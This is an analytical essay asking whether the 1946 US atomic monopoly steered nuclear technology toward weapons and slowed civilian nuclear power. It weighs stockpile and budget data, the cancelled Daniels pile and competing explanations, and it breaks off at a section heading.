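# Does strict state control of a dangerous technology entrench its military uses and stall its civilian ones?

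## What exactly is claimed, and how could it be true?

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is used mainly for explosives and electricity. Governments have controlled both uses more tightly than most technologies, and the two have fared very differently. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026) reports that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. Reactors supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, down from around 17% in the mid-1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026).

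Both numbers need context. The arsenals are well below their Cold War size. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) puts the American peak alone at 31,255 warheads, in 1967. Nuclear output set a record in 2025. Its share fell because total electricity supply grew faster. Output has declined in western Europe, stayed flat in North America and grown strongly in Asia, so any stall is mostly in the West.

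Some writers trace the contrast to how governments, above all the US government, took charge of the technology. State control here means any legal power a government has to decide who may develop, own, use, publish or export a technology. In 1946 Congress chose about the strictest form of control possible when it passed the Atomic Energy Act. According to the Michigan Law Review article *Nuclear Power*, the act required the government to own all "special nuclear material", which is used in bombs and reactor fuel, whether it was for military or civil purposes. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the whole enterprise.

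The writers draw a general lesson from this history, that strict state control entrenches a technology's most dangerous uses and holds back its useful ones. An essay from FEE, a free-market foundation, complains of a "socialized atom" and of bureaucracies that gave up their powers reluctantly. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a newsletter essay that does not oppose regulation as such, blames nuclear electricity's poor record on the technology's military-first origins. The same history now appears in arguments over AI. The news site OODA Loop cites the AEC as a warning against nationalization, while *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misguiding policy.

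### Four separate claims

The lesson runs together several things that could be true or false independently of one another.

- Steering: strict state control pushes a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military applications) toward its military uses, and keeps it there.
- Slowing: strict control makes civilian use arrive later, grow more slowly or level off lower than it otherwise would.
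- Leakage: strict control fails to keep the weapon out of rivals' hands.
- Comparison: looser control would have produced a better result overall.

Entrenchment means that military uses gain budgets, institutions and technical head starts that outlast the reason for them. A government that builds bombs during a war and stops afterwards has steered its technology toward military use without entrenching that use. Entrenchment is much harder to show than the existence of a large arsenal.

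State control could also steer a technology toward military uses without slowing its civilian ones. A rich enough government could build weapons and power stations at the same time, and a bomb programme might leave behind reactors, engineers and fuel plants that civilians would otherwise have waited decades for. Leakage is weak evidence against control, because a monopoly that only delays a rival's bomb by five years may still have been worth having.

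The comparison matters most for policy, but it is the claim with the least direct evidence, since nobody can rerun 1946. The Slow Boring essay illustrates the difficulty. It describes its exercise as "inherently speculative" and imagines a Germany in which Hitler never takes power, with no world war and no crash programme to build a bomb. Research reactors appear one by one over the years, someone asks whether they could make electricity at a reasonable cost, and the regulators who oversee other power plants oversee these too. Commercial reactors arrive later than they really did, but they spread further.

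This may well be right, but it describes a world without the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, rather than one in which Congress passed a looser law in 1946, when the bomb already existed and had already alarmed the Soviet Union. A policymaker choosing how strictly to control a dangerous technology faces the second sort of situation. The essay also accepts that military money brought reactors sooner. If so, the claim that state control slowed civilian nuclear power is false about when it arrived, and could be true only about how far it eventually spread.

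### Some nuclear physics

A few physical facts explain why governments found it hard to control the bomb without also controlling the power plant.

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of these splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Fissile material is material that can support a chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium, or uranium with enough of the isotope uranium-235. In a bomb, the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second. A reactor holds it steady, so that each fission leads on average to exactly one more, and uses the heat to boil water and drive a turbine.

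Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. The same kind of plant can produce both, and enriching uranium to the first few percent takes more than half of the total work of reaching 90%.

The second way to get material for a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate from the used fuel. A reactor that runs on uranium therefore makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants any. Britain's Calder Hall station, completed in 1956, existed primarily to make plutonium for weapons, with electricity as a secondary product, according to Slow Boring.

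### Kinds of control

Control comes in degrees. The table runs from the loosest form to the strictest.

| Form | What the government decides | What private parties can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Who may operate, and on what conditions | Own, invent, publish and sell, within the conditions |
| Export control | Which foreigners may receive the technology | Nearly everything at home |
| Classification | Who may know | Work on the subject only with a clearance, and publish little |
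| State monopoly | Everything, as sole owner of the key materials, facilities and knowledge | Work as contractors |

The ranking is rough, and governments usually combine several forms. American law has an unusually severe kind of classification for nuclear matters, called Restricted Data, under which information about nuclear weapons and fissile material is secret from the moment it exists, unless officials declassify it. When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it mixed licensing with state ownership. The government could license fissile material to users for a fee but, as FEE complains, it remained the owner. The nuclear case is therefore a series of regimes of decreasing strictness, and a criticism of the 1946 monopoly does not automatically apply to licensing.

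All these are forms of national control, under which one government holds the technology and the others must guess what it is doing with it. International control would put the same materials under a body that answers to several governments, or at least give that body a right to inspect. Private firms might find this just as strict, but rival states would see it differently. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, inspection can relieve immediate fears and give warning of later dangers. If strict control went wrong in 1946, the cause may have been its strictness or the fact that it was national, and critics of the monopoly seldom distinguish the two.

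### How control could favour the military

Anyone who thinks that control entrenches military use owes an account of how it does so. The simplest begins with ownership.

Suppose one agency owns all the country's fissile material and does not have enough. The armed forces want a definite number of bombs by a definite date, and the president backs them. The civilian customer is an industry that does not exist yet and has few supporters in Congress. Investors who believed in nuclear electricity could pay for their own uranium plant in an open market, but under a monopoly they have to wait while the agency designs its next plant for the armed forces, the customer it already has.

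Something like this happened in 1947. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told President Truman that the country did not have enough atomic bombs to matter in a war, according to Energy from Thorium, an enthusiasts' site that draws on his recollections. Making bombs became the agency's immediate task. Looking back in 1953 on the years since, Time magazine reported "brisk demand" for bombs and little public or congressional demand for atomic power.

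Rationing alone does not entrench military use, though, because the material is free for other uses once the arsenal is full. For the military programme to outlast its original reason, somebody must keep supplying new ones. The literature on bureaucratic politics, which studies how agencies' interests shape policy, suggests who might do this. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) lays out the usual sequence. Scientists in state laboratories think up new weapons because the work is technically exciting and brings in money and prestige. They find or create sponsors in the armed services. Together they win over politicians by shaping their beliefs about the benefits and drawbacks. On this view, weapons programmes are "solutions looking for a problem", and foreign threats give their backers the opportunity to get them approved.

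Much about the American stockpile fits such a story. Norris estimates that the United States built about 66,500 warheads of roughly 100 types, designed at two laboratories and spread over four armed services, each anxious not to be left out. In 1956 and 1957 the Army general James Gavin told a congressional committee that the Army alone required 151,000 warheads. Norris thinks the numbers, large or small, were arbitrary, and that officials could stretch the idea of deterrence to justify any of them.

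This mechanism may require only a big military customer with several competing branches, not a state monopoly. Norris also counts close to 5,000 bombers that the Air Force has bought since 1945 for nuclear missions, and private companies built them. Rivalry between the services increased orders in that industry even though the government did not own it. Jervis, too, writes of pressure from a military-industrial complex, which contractors can exert just as state laboratories can.

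Secrecy is different because it rests directly on the law. Outsiders cannot correct a cost estimate that they cannot see. Sagan gives an example from India, where the debate was only half secret. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that an arsenal of 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the separation plants and the development projects that would lose scientists to the weapons work. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had estimates of $42 million to $84 million, and he rebuked legislators for repeating Bhabha's number. If the whole discussion had been classified, the low figure might have gone uncorrected.

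Secrecy shuts out competitors as well as critics, since a company that cannot read the data on existing reactors will struggle to design a cheaper one. Power Magazine names an "overwhelming reliance on secrecy" as one of two traits that dominated the American government's handling of atomic energy during and after the war, along with hubris about technology. People with clearances do still argue with each other. Jervis recalls that opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin of safety was large enough without one. Classification limited who could take part in that dispute but did not prevent it.

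Secrecy may also do harm abroad. Jervis's article is the standard account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe, even when nobody wants a war. The dilemma gets worse when leaders fail to see that their own arms can frighten others. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, assuring the Senate in 1949 that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. A leader who believes this will take any objection from Moscow as proof of bad intent.

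By this reasoning, a secret monopoly leads a rival to prepare for the worst, because the rival cannot see what the monopoly's laboratories are making. Those preparations then give the laboratories a real threat to cite, and their budgets grow.

A more open American programme might not have calmed Stalin. In Jervis's account, the arms themselves cause the alarm and secrecy can only add to it, so openness would have calmed Stalin only if he feared what the Americans were hiding more than the bomb they had just used on Hiroshima. Montgomery (2006) gives a further reason for doubt, arguing in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. The atomic bomb is hard to fit into those conditions, because the same weapon can deter an attack or carry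 one out.

The last possible link is public opinion. People who first met nuclear technology as a weapon may go on treating power stations as a kind of weapon. Their opposition hinders power stations more than the arsenal, because power stations need local consent and the arsenal mostly does not. The Slow Boring essay argues that the German movement against nuclear electricity drew much of its strength from protests against American Pershing missiles. It also cites survey research, with findings that go back to the 1970s, in which support for nuclear energy rises when the question mentions "generating electricity". The researchers say the phrase might keep respondents from thinking of bombs, or it might simply remind them of a benefit they like. Hiroshima would have frightened people whoever owned the uranium, but the law of 1946 could add a visible connection by putting one agency in charge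 of both the bombs and the power plants.

### Three other explanations

Even if the critics are right that a strict monopoly was followed by a huge arsenal, a disappointing power industry and a growing list of nuclear states, the monopoly may have caused none of these.

Governments monopolize the technologies that look militarily decisive, and a militarily decisive technology will have large military uses under any law. The order of events in the United States gives this selection explanation some support. According to Slow Boring, most of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion went on reactors and other plants for making fissile material, and only about a tenth went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. So the industry Congress nationalized was already a bomb industry when it wrote the Atomic Energy Act. A history from Y-12, a government site, adds that the Act itself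 stressed military needs and secrecy because relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse. The monopoly therefore can't have caused the military tilt that American nuclear technology already had in 1947, though it could have caused what happened later.

Researchers could separate selection from steering by comparing technologies of similar military value under different degrees of control, or by following one technology through a change in the law while its military value stayed the same. If the military share of money, materials and talent keeps growing after the armed forces' needs have levelled off, and shrinks when the law loosens, selection cannot explain it. If the share follows military need however strict the law is, steering is not needed to explain it.

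Proponents of the threat explanation say that states, whatever their domestic laws, build nuclear weapons because their enemies have them or may soon get them. Sagan calls this the security model and describes it fairly before criticizing it. In this account of the arms race, the Soviet Union responded to the United States, Britain and France to the Soviet Union, China to American threats and then Soviet hostility, India to China, and Pakistan to India. Stalin's reported remark to his atomic scientists in August 1945, "The balance has been destroyed," fits this model.

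Part of Sagan's objection is that scholars start from a decision to build a bomb and work backwards to a threat they assume must have caused it. Critics of the AEC can make the same mistake by starting from a disappointing industry and assuming the monopoly must have spoiled it. Sagan proposes examining how the decision to build a bomb was made. If a threat drove it, we would expect soldiers and diplomats to have taken part, and the state to have either started a crash programme soon after its rival's test or seriously sought an ally's protection.

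India had none of these. In 1963, US intelligence agencies thought it could test a weapon within four or five years, but the test came in 1974, a decade after China's. Indian officials never consistently sought guarantees from the nuclear powers. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a few advisers and scientists from the nuclear establishment. Her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Her government was deeply unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

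This is good evidence that a state nuclear establishment can press for a bomb for its own reasons. It is weaker evidence of entrenchment, because Sagan also reports that no systematic weapons programme followed the test. He does not regard the case as proof. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several countries and concludes that the security model still holds because, although domestic politics matters a great deal, security concerns shape it.

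The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The realists whom Sagan criticizes (theorists who explain policy by the struggle for security among states) allow that bureaucratic battles can decide whether a country builds 500 long-range missiles or 1,000. They deny only that such battles decide whether it responds to an armed enemy. One could then hold that a threat made some American arsenal close to inevitable, and that laboratories and rival services expanded it to 31,255 warheads. The timing of orders would test this position. If the threat drove them, orders should rise and fall with Soviet actions. If laboratories and services steered the buildup, orders should continue even when intelligence about the enemy gives no reason for them, and the proposals should start in the laboratories.

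The main rival explanation on the civilian side is that nuclear electricity disappointed because it was expensive and coal was cheap. IEER (1999), a research institute critical of nuclear power, describes government and corporate studies that forecast poor economics before anyone had built a commercial plant. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, the United States declassified and shared large amounts of reactor technology in the 1950s, but cheap oil and coal still held the world to a handful of large plants. If the law had been the obstacle, one would expect many more plants to have followed.

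Time's article from the period reported a speech by Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner whom the magazine called "an ardent free-enterprise man". The AEC had spent several years finding out whether private companies would develop nuclear power. Murray said that many wanted to take part, but all of them wanted the government to pay in one way or another. *The State & Nuclear Power* (1978), from the anarchist paper Fifth Estate, likewise describes most companies as hesitant after the war, with General Electric and Monsanto among the exceptions.

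The reluctance of Murray's companies fits the cost explanation and the slowing claim about equally well. When they answered, the 1946 law did not let them own their fuel, and a firm in that position has good reason to ask the government to pay, however promising the technology.

Some evidence even suggests that government sped up civilian nuclear power. IEER attributes the rush to build a first commercial plant to Cold War propaganda, when there was no economic need for one. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* reports that in 1963 Lilienthal blamed his own side's excessive advocacy of nuclear power on a determination to prove that the atom had a peaceful use. Murray worried about the weapons programme's dependence on foreign uranium. According to Time, Belgium and South Africa wanted to know how to build power plants in return for their uranium, so the weapons programme's needs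 pushed civilian work forward.

If cost was the obstacle to civilian nuclear power, countries with expensive fuel should have built more reactors than countries with cheap coal, whatever their laws, and loosening the law should have changed little. If state control was the obstacle, companies with their own money should have been waiting for permission, and construction should have picked up soon after they got it. The two can also be entangled. Secrecy may raise costs by keeping engineers from learning from one another, and an early military design may become the civilian standard because it came first, which economists call lock-in. To rule out the state monopoly as a cause, one would therefore have to show both that nuclear electricity was too expensive and that it would have cost as much without the monopoly.

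## What did the American nuclear monopoly do with its materials and money?

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress set civilian aims for atomic energy, including a higher standard of living and stronger competition in private enterprise, but made them all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The rest of the law followed this priority, although it left more room for civilian work than its critics usually acknowledge.

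### What the law required

The AEC became the sole owner of every facility that could produce fissile material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took ownership of the fissile material. A university or hospital could borrow some, but no borrower could have enough for a weapon. Private parties could still own natural uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or export it once it had been mined.

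The rule on facilities was the important one for electricity. A reactor that runs on uranium makes plutonium, so a power station counted as a factory for bomb material. The Act forbade the AEC to license any private activity that incidentally produced fissile material, apart from small-scale research. A company could therefore run a large power reactor for the government under contract, but could not own one. Congress did foresee nuclear electricity. A short clause headed "byproduct power" let the AEC sell utilities any useful energy given off by the plants that made fissile material.

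Licensing other commercial uses was slow. The AEC first had to decide that a use was developed enough to have practical value. It then had to write a report on the social, political, economic and international effects, which the president would send to Congress with his recommendations. The AEC could issue a licence only after Congress had been in session for another ninety days, and it could revoke the licence at any time.

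This was somewhat circular, because a company could not get a licence until somebody had shown that the technology was practical. But research needed no licence, and Congress defined research broadly enough to include building and testing experimental models. A group of companies could in principle have built its own small demonstration reactor, provided the AEC was willing to lend the fuel.

The group would also have needed clearances, because in 1946 Restricted Data covered the use of fissile material "in the production of power" as well as the making of bombs. Anyone who wanted access had to wait for the Federal Bureau of Investigation to report on their character, associations and loyalty. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The AEC could not exchange information on industrial uses with any other country, including allies,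 until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

In the patent clauses, Congress abolished patents on anything useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and promised to compensate inventors who lost one. An inventor of a civilian device that used fissile material could still hold a patent, but if the AEC declared it "affected with the public interest", the inventor had to let every licensed company use it for a reasonable royalty. This reduced the usual reward for inventing a better reactor but did not eliminate it.

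Congress seems to have regarded some of this as provisional. It wrote that the law would need revision from time to time, and that any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting provisions. No such treaty followed, and the national monopoly remained in place.

### Civilian commissioners and military customers

Supporters of the Act had fought to take atomic energy away from the Army, and they succeeded. The AEC was run by five commissioners who could hold no other job, which ruled out serving officers. But the organization below them favoured the armed forces. Congress required four divisions, for research, production, engineering and military application, and required an officer to head the last. It did not require a division for power, and the AEC had no director of reactor development until 1949.

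The armed services also had a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on anything the committee considered military, including the allocation of fissile material for military research. If the committee disagreed with a decision, it could appeal to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president. Electricity companies had no equivalent committee. Once a year the president decided how much fissile material to produce and whether to continue making bombs, so he considered the largest decisions about supply as questions of defence.

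The early disputes between civilians and soldiers were largely about who would hold the weapons. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history of 1947 to 1952, describes a meeting in August 1947 at which General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, suggested that the president hand all the weapons to the armed forces. The AEC's staff worked out a compromise in which a civilian official was responsible for the stockpile and a general guarded it. In November the liaison committee wrote that the forces must have "actual custody of the completed weapons". The commissioners resisted. But a civilian agency can keep custody of the weapons and still spend most of its money making them.

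Hewlett and Duncan, the AEC's own historians, had complete access to its files. They organized their book around what they call an "inexorable shift" in the agency's aims, from hope for the peaceful atom to acceptance that national security came first. They date the clearest break to the summer of 1949, when the Soviet Union carried out its first nuclear test. Their judgement carries some weight because official historians might have been expected to play the shift down.

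### Warheads

The stockpile figures show the same shift. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the totals up to 1961, and the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) continues the series.

| Year | Warheads | Year | Warheads | Year | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
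| 1946 | 9 | 1954 | 1,703 | 1962 | 25,540 |
| 1947 | 13 | 1955 | 2,422 | 1963 | 28,133 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1956 | 3,692 | 1964 | 29,463 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1957 | 5,543 | 1965 | 31,139 |
| 1950 | 299 | 1958 | 7,345 | 1966 | 31,175 |
| 1951 | 438 | 1959 | 12,298 | 1967 | 31,255 |
| 1952 | 841 | 1960 | 18,638 | | |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1961 | 22,229 | | |

Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) traces the numbers in this table to releases in 1993 and 2010, so for decades American voters argued about nuclear policy without knowing how many weapons their government had.

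The AEC also built warheads faster than the totals suggest, because it was constantly replacing old designs. Norris describes "great dynamism and turnover" from the mid-1950s. In 1960, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the AEC built at least 7,178 warheads, or nearly twenty a day, and retired 838. The stockpile's total explosive power peaked that year and fell by almost half in 1961, while the number of warheads kept rising.

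Congress loosened the law in August 1954, when the country had about 1,700 warheads, and roughly 95% of the growth to the 1967 peak came afterwards. This timing is awkward for critics of the monopoly. If tight legal control of civilian users had fed the arsenal, loosening it should have affected the warhead count, but the count shows no effect.

The new law let companies into nuclear power but left weapons entirely with the government, and the plants used to make the later warheads were designed under the old law. The critic can point to both facts, but they shift the blame from the 1946 restrictions on private industry to the weapons programme itself, which no plausible Congress would have opened to private competition.

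### Dollars

The AEC's accounts show what the civilian side received. An appendix in which Hewlett and Duncan set out its spending has a separate line for reactors from fiscal year 1949. The main items, in millions of dollars, were these:

| | 1949 | 1950 | 1951 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and fissile material | 110.6 | 168.5 | 188.3 | 278.3 |
| Weapons | 92.4 | 112.0 | 163.6 | 229.2 |
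| Plant construction | 255.5 | 256.1 | 459.2 | 1,082.2 |
| Reactor development | 19.3 | 31.5 | 44.5 | 64.4 |
| Physical sciences | 26.1 | 28.9 | 29.8 | 34.7 |
| Biology and medicine | 15.2 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| All spending | 631.9 | 670.9 | 953.8 | 1,766.4 |

Most of the remainder went to administration and running the towns where the AEC's workers lived. The categories changed slightly between 1949 and 1950, so small differences between those years mean little.

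Reactor development always received less than 5% of the budget, and the civilian share was probably smaller, because the figure appears to include submarine engines. Two of the five experimental reactors the AEC approved in these years were submarine prototypes. A third was a power reactor at West Milton, New York. The AEC cancelled it in March 1950, eight months after construction began, and its technology went into one of the submarine designs.

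The construction line reflects a programme, begun in 1950, to expand the plants that made fissile material. The programme eventually cost about $3 billion. New plants went up at Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky, and by 1952 the AEC was planning another at Portsmouth, Ohio. Materials, weapons and construction together took 90% of all spending that year. Some of the construction money must have paid for laboratories and other things with civilian value, so military spending within those three lines was at most 90% of the total.

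This heavily military budget supports the steering claim, at least as a description, but gives less support to the slowing claim. Spending on reactors more than tripled in three years, slightly faster than spending as a whole. Civilian research took a smaller share of the 1952 budget because the weapons plants were growing so quickly, and no one had to cut research to pay for them. Private sources would not obviously have spent more than $64 million a year on reactors under a looser law.

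The law also doesn't easily explain the budget's timing, because it barely changed between 1947 and 1953. Spending rose by 6% in fiscal 1950, the year that included the Soviet test. After the Korean War began in June 1950, it rose by 42%, and then by 85%. Budgets lag behind events, so the Soviet test probably contributed to the later increases, but this sequence is what we would expect if threats drove spending.

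Hewlett and Duncan also describe how Congress and the armed forces demanded more production in the summer of 1951. That fits poorly with the idea that the state's own laboratories invented the need for weapons, although some of their scientists had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb. The growth from 9 warheads to 50 by 1948, before any rival had one, is better evidence that the programme drove its own growth, though 50 is a small number.

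The industry was only partly socialized, because the government owned the plants but firms such as General Electric and du Pont built and ran them. At the end of 1952, by Hewlett and Duncan's count, the AEC had 6,703 employees and its contractors had 135,967. The monopoly therefore gave a few large companies years of nuclear experience that their competitors could not get.

### The Daniels pile

Aggregate figures cannot show whether the monopoly blocked a civilian project that would otherwise have gone ahead. The best candidate for such a project is the Daniels pile ("pile" was the early word for a reactor), which the Manhattan Project began and the AEC dropped.

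Farrington Daniels was a chemist who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Atomic Insights' *Why did the US Atomic Energy Commission kill Daniels Pile in 1947?*, an article on a pro-nuclear website, describes the reactor he designed. Helium would carry heat out of the reactor at 650°C and boil water for a turbine. The reactor would produce 40 megawatts of heat and 10 to 15 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small town. It would need 33 pounds of uranium-235, embedded in more than ten tons of beryllium oxide, a heat-resistant ceramic that slows neutrons so they split uranium more readily. Daniels's team at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, finished a 147-page preliminary report in November 1946. Companies had lent him engineers for free.

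The AEC took over in January 1947. In July, according to Atomic Insights, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, told the team that the AEC would no longer support the design work. The borrowed engineers could join a military reactor project or return to their employers. Hewlett and Duncan give a slightly different account, in which Wilson and his research director had cancelled the reactor but still hadn't plainly told Daniels so in November.

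There are three competing accounts of the decision. Daniels said that the Cold War had begun and the AEC had decided "what we needed is more bombs, not more kilowatts". Hewlett and Duncan write that the managers acted "for technical reasons" and that Daniels was overlooking difficulties in his design. Lewis Strauss, one of the first AEC commissioners, recalled in his 1962 memoir that eminent scientists had advised the commission that nuclear power would not pay.

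Daniels was an interested party, but the commissioners' own explanation partly supports him. When their scientific advisers complained in October 1947 about the lack of progress on reactors, the commissioners replied, in Hewlett and Duncan's summary, that the trouble came from "their preoccupation with production and weapons". The choice offered to the borrowed engineers also supports Daniels. It is a direct case of steering, since the AEC moved trained people from a civilian reactor to a military one.

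A shortage of bomb material is a less convincing reason. In November 1947 the AEC was about to approve another experimental reactor, a breeder, which is designed to make more fissile material than it consumes. Hewlett and Duncan report that the breeder would divert 40 kilograms of uranium-235 from weapons. Daniels wanted 15 for his reactor. It would have needed more once it was running, because producing a megawatt of heat for a day uses up about a gram of uranium-235, and at full power the reactor would have burned its whole first load in about a year. Still, if the AEC could spare 40 kilograms for one experiment, it could have found 15 for another if it had wanted the result.

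The AEC mostly did not want to demonstrate nuclear electricity. In October 1947 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that Congress had created to advise the AEC, recommended that the agency not waste time on projects like the Daniels reactor. The members thought everyone knew that a reactor could generate electricity and that demonstrating it would teach them little. They preferred research on materials and components, and they wanted the breeder reactor. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the chairman, and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, believed that scientists had much to do before engineers could design a power station.

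Other experts disagreed. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the same committee, thought building a high-temperature reactor was the best way to find out what was wrong with it. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, had told the commissioners over dinner to use Daniels's design and "light a few light bulbs with it". He compared it to a Model T and said it did not matter that the first one would lose money. In October the committee, apparently seeing no contradiction, proposed putting Lawrence in charge of reactor development, but the commissioners did not take up the idea.

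Hewlett and Duncan's account of the decision mentions technical reasons but does not list them. Atomic Insights objects that the design was fairly mature, and that part of the project's reputation for poor management came from a three-month study of an alternative material, which the laboratory's research chief had requested and later apologized for. This answers the charge of mismanagement better than the charge of technical difficulty. Nobody had run a helium-cooled reactor at 650°C, and a preliminary report could not establish whether the ceramic would survive.

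Most likely, scientists who cared about reactors sincerely preferred a different reactor, and commissioners who were worried about bombs had no strong wish to overrule them. A private company's research director could have made the same choice, but under the monopoly Daniels had nowhere else to go. The AEC owned the uranium-235, and the companies that had lent him engineers could not have continued without it. He was still complaining about this in 1950, when he told fellow chemists that industry would take risks "which Government is too cautious to take".

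It is unclear whether industry would have paid for a reactor. Lending a few engineers costs far less than building one, and nobody asked the companies to pay. By not going ahead, the AEC may have caused a short delay. The United States might otherwise have had a small, uneconomic power reactor a year or two before December 1951, when the breeder in Idaho lit its first light bulbs.

### Did the monopoly cause the delay?

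FEE's essay complaining of a "socialized atom" makes the longest case against the monopoly. Its author also wrote the article on the Daniels pile, and Atomic Insights' *The First Atomic Age* (1995) is a reprint of the essay with a later comment. The essay argues that protesters, costs and regulation all hurt nuclear power, but that they were symptoms of the industry having begun as a socialist enterprise.

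The argument is that by 1946 the basic physics was decades old, scientists were confident that fission could produce useful heat, and with any other technology inventors would have started experimenting. Instead, Congress made the knowledge secret and the material public property. The new agency spent years organizing itself while many of the wartime scientists went home. When officials finally turned to civilian power, they consulted the electricity companies and the contractors they already knew, but not shipowners, railway executives or steelmakers, who also buy a great deal of energy. Because of the secrecy, most of these other buyers did not know what a reactor could do for them.

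The last step of the argument is the most persuasive. A planner can only choose among the uses he has thought of, while a market would have let in people with unusual ideas and their own money. The law also mattered most at this step, because its secrecy clauses covered nuclear power as well as bombs.

But the essay overstates the law when it says that inventors had to surrender their patents on any device that used fissile material. Congress generally let them keep the patent but required them to share it for a royalty, though the AEC could take a patent over with compensation. The essay also says that the government declared uranium to be federal property, which was true of enriched uranium but not of the natural metal.

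Its alternative history has bigger problems. Like the Slow Boring essay, it assumes away both Hitler and the bomb. An entrepreneur then sells reactors that run on natural uranium to the owners of ocean liners. Such reactors need large cores, with graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and would have been awkward to fit into a ship. By the time anyone realizes that uranium can also explode, the essay says, it is "far too late" to impose a government monopoly. The author presents this as a happy ending, but it would leave shipping companies holding plutonium, which is a proliferation risk.

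The usual reply is that nuclear power had no market anyway. Hewlett and Duncan summarize a statement on the subject that the General Advisory Committee adopted in November 1947. The committee said that nuclear plants would always cost more to build than coal or oil plants. Unless breeding worked, it said, nuclear electricity could compete only where other fuel was expensive, or if uranium concentrate fell well below $100 a pound. Even under the most favourable circumstances, the committee did not expect nuclear fuel to replace a considerable part of the world's power supply within twenty years.

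The forecast came true. Nuclear stations supplied very little of the world's electricity in 1967, even though uranium turned out to be far more plentiful than the committee feared. But the forecast may have helped bring about this result, because the committee advised the only body allowed to build nuclear stations.

The committee's statement also shows how secrecy distorted the argument. Members drafted it in the summer, and AEC staff then argued for months over whether to make it public. Any mention of raw materials or breeding would lead reporters towards classified facts, because the government had released nothing about breeding. The military representatives wanted to publish because they thought a gloomy forecast might calm Europeans who suspected America of withholding a source of energy, and might encourage them to sell uranium. So in 1947 the government was withholding evidence in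 favour of its own monopoly. An investor considering nuclear power could not learn how a reactor worked or why the government's scientists were pessimistic.

Defenders of the AEC also cite older advice. Strauss wrote that the commissioners had read a report by a committee under Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves. The committee found that reactors built solely for commercial power did not appear "economically sound". If Strauss was right, experts had doubts before the Act, so the monopoly can't have caused them.

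Atomic Insights tried to check this and found a declassified paper from October 1944, which it identifies as the Tolman report. The paper doesn't include the sentence and gives nearly the opposite view, that the chief obstacle to a nuclear power plant was "lack of a directive or order to make one". It recommends that the government sponsor one. The article concludes that Strauss misreported his source.

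The conclusion may be unfair to Strauss. Tolman's committee on postwar policy appears to have delivered its report in December 1944, two months after the date on the paper that Atomic Insights examined, so the two may well be separate documents. The October paper is still evidence that some wartime reactor scientists thought the development of nuclear power depended on a decision to pursue it. Even they wanted the government to make that decision and weren't counting on private investors. They suggested supplying power to submarines, remote military bases and experimental settlements in Alaska.

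The AEC's record outside electricity is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that it starved civilian uses of materials and money. Hewlett and Duncan report that by the end of 1952 it had a dozen experimental or research reactors and was funding hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories. It distributed radioactive isotopes, the by-products of its reactors, for research and medicine, and in August 1947 the commissioners agreed to send them abroad. Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, a nuclear engineer's guide to the next volume of the official history, reports heavy spending on cancer treatment and on studies that used isotopes to trace how the body handles drugs.

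Isotopes flourished under the same law and officials that did so little for electricity. One difference is that isotopes came from reactors the AEC was already running and did not use up bomb material, whereas a power industry would have needed large amounts of uranium-235, engineering labour and construction money. Congress had also told the AEC to give medicine and research priority when distributing isotopes. This suggests that any damage the monopoly did came from rationing resources the weapons programme also needed, and that civilian uses could do well if they did not compete with bombs.

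### Loosening the law

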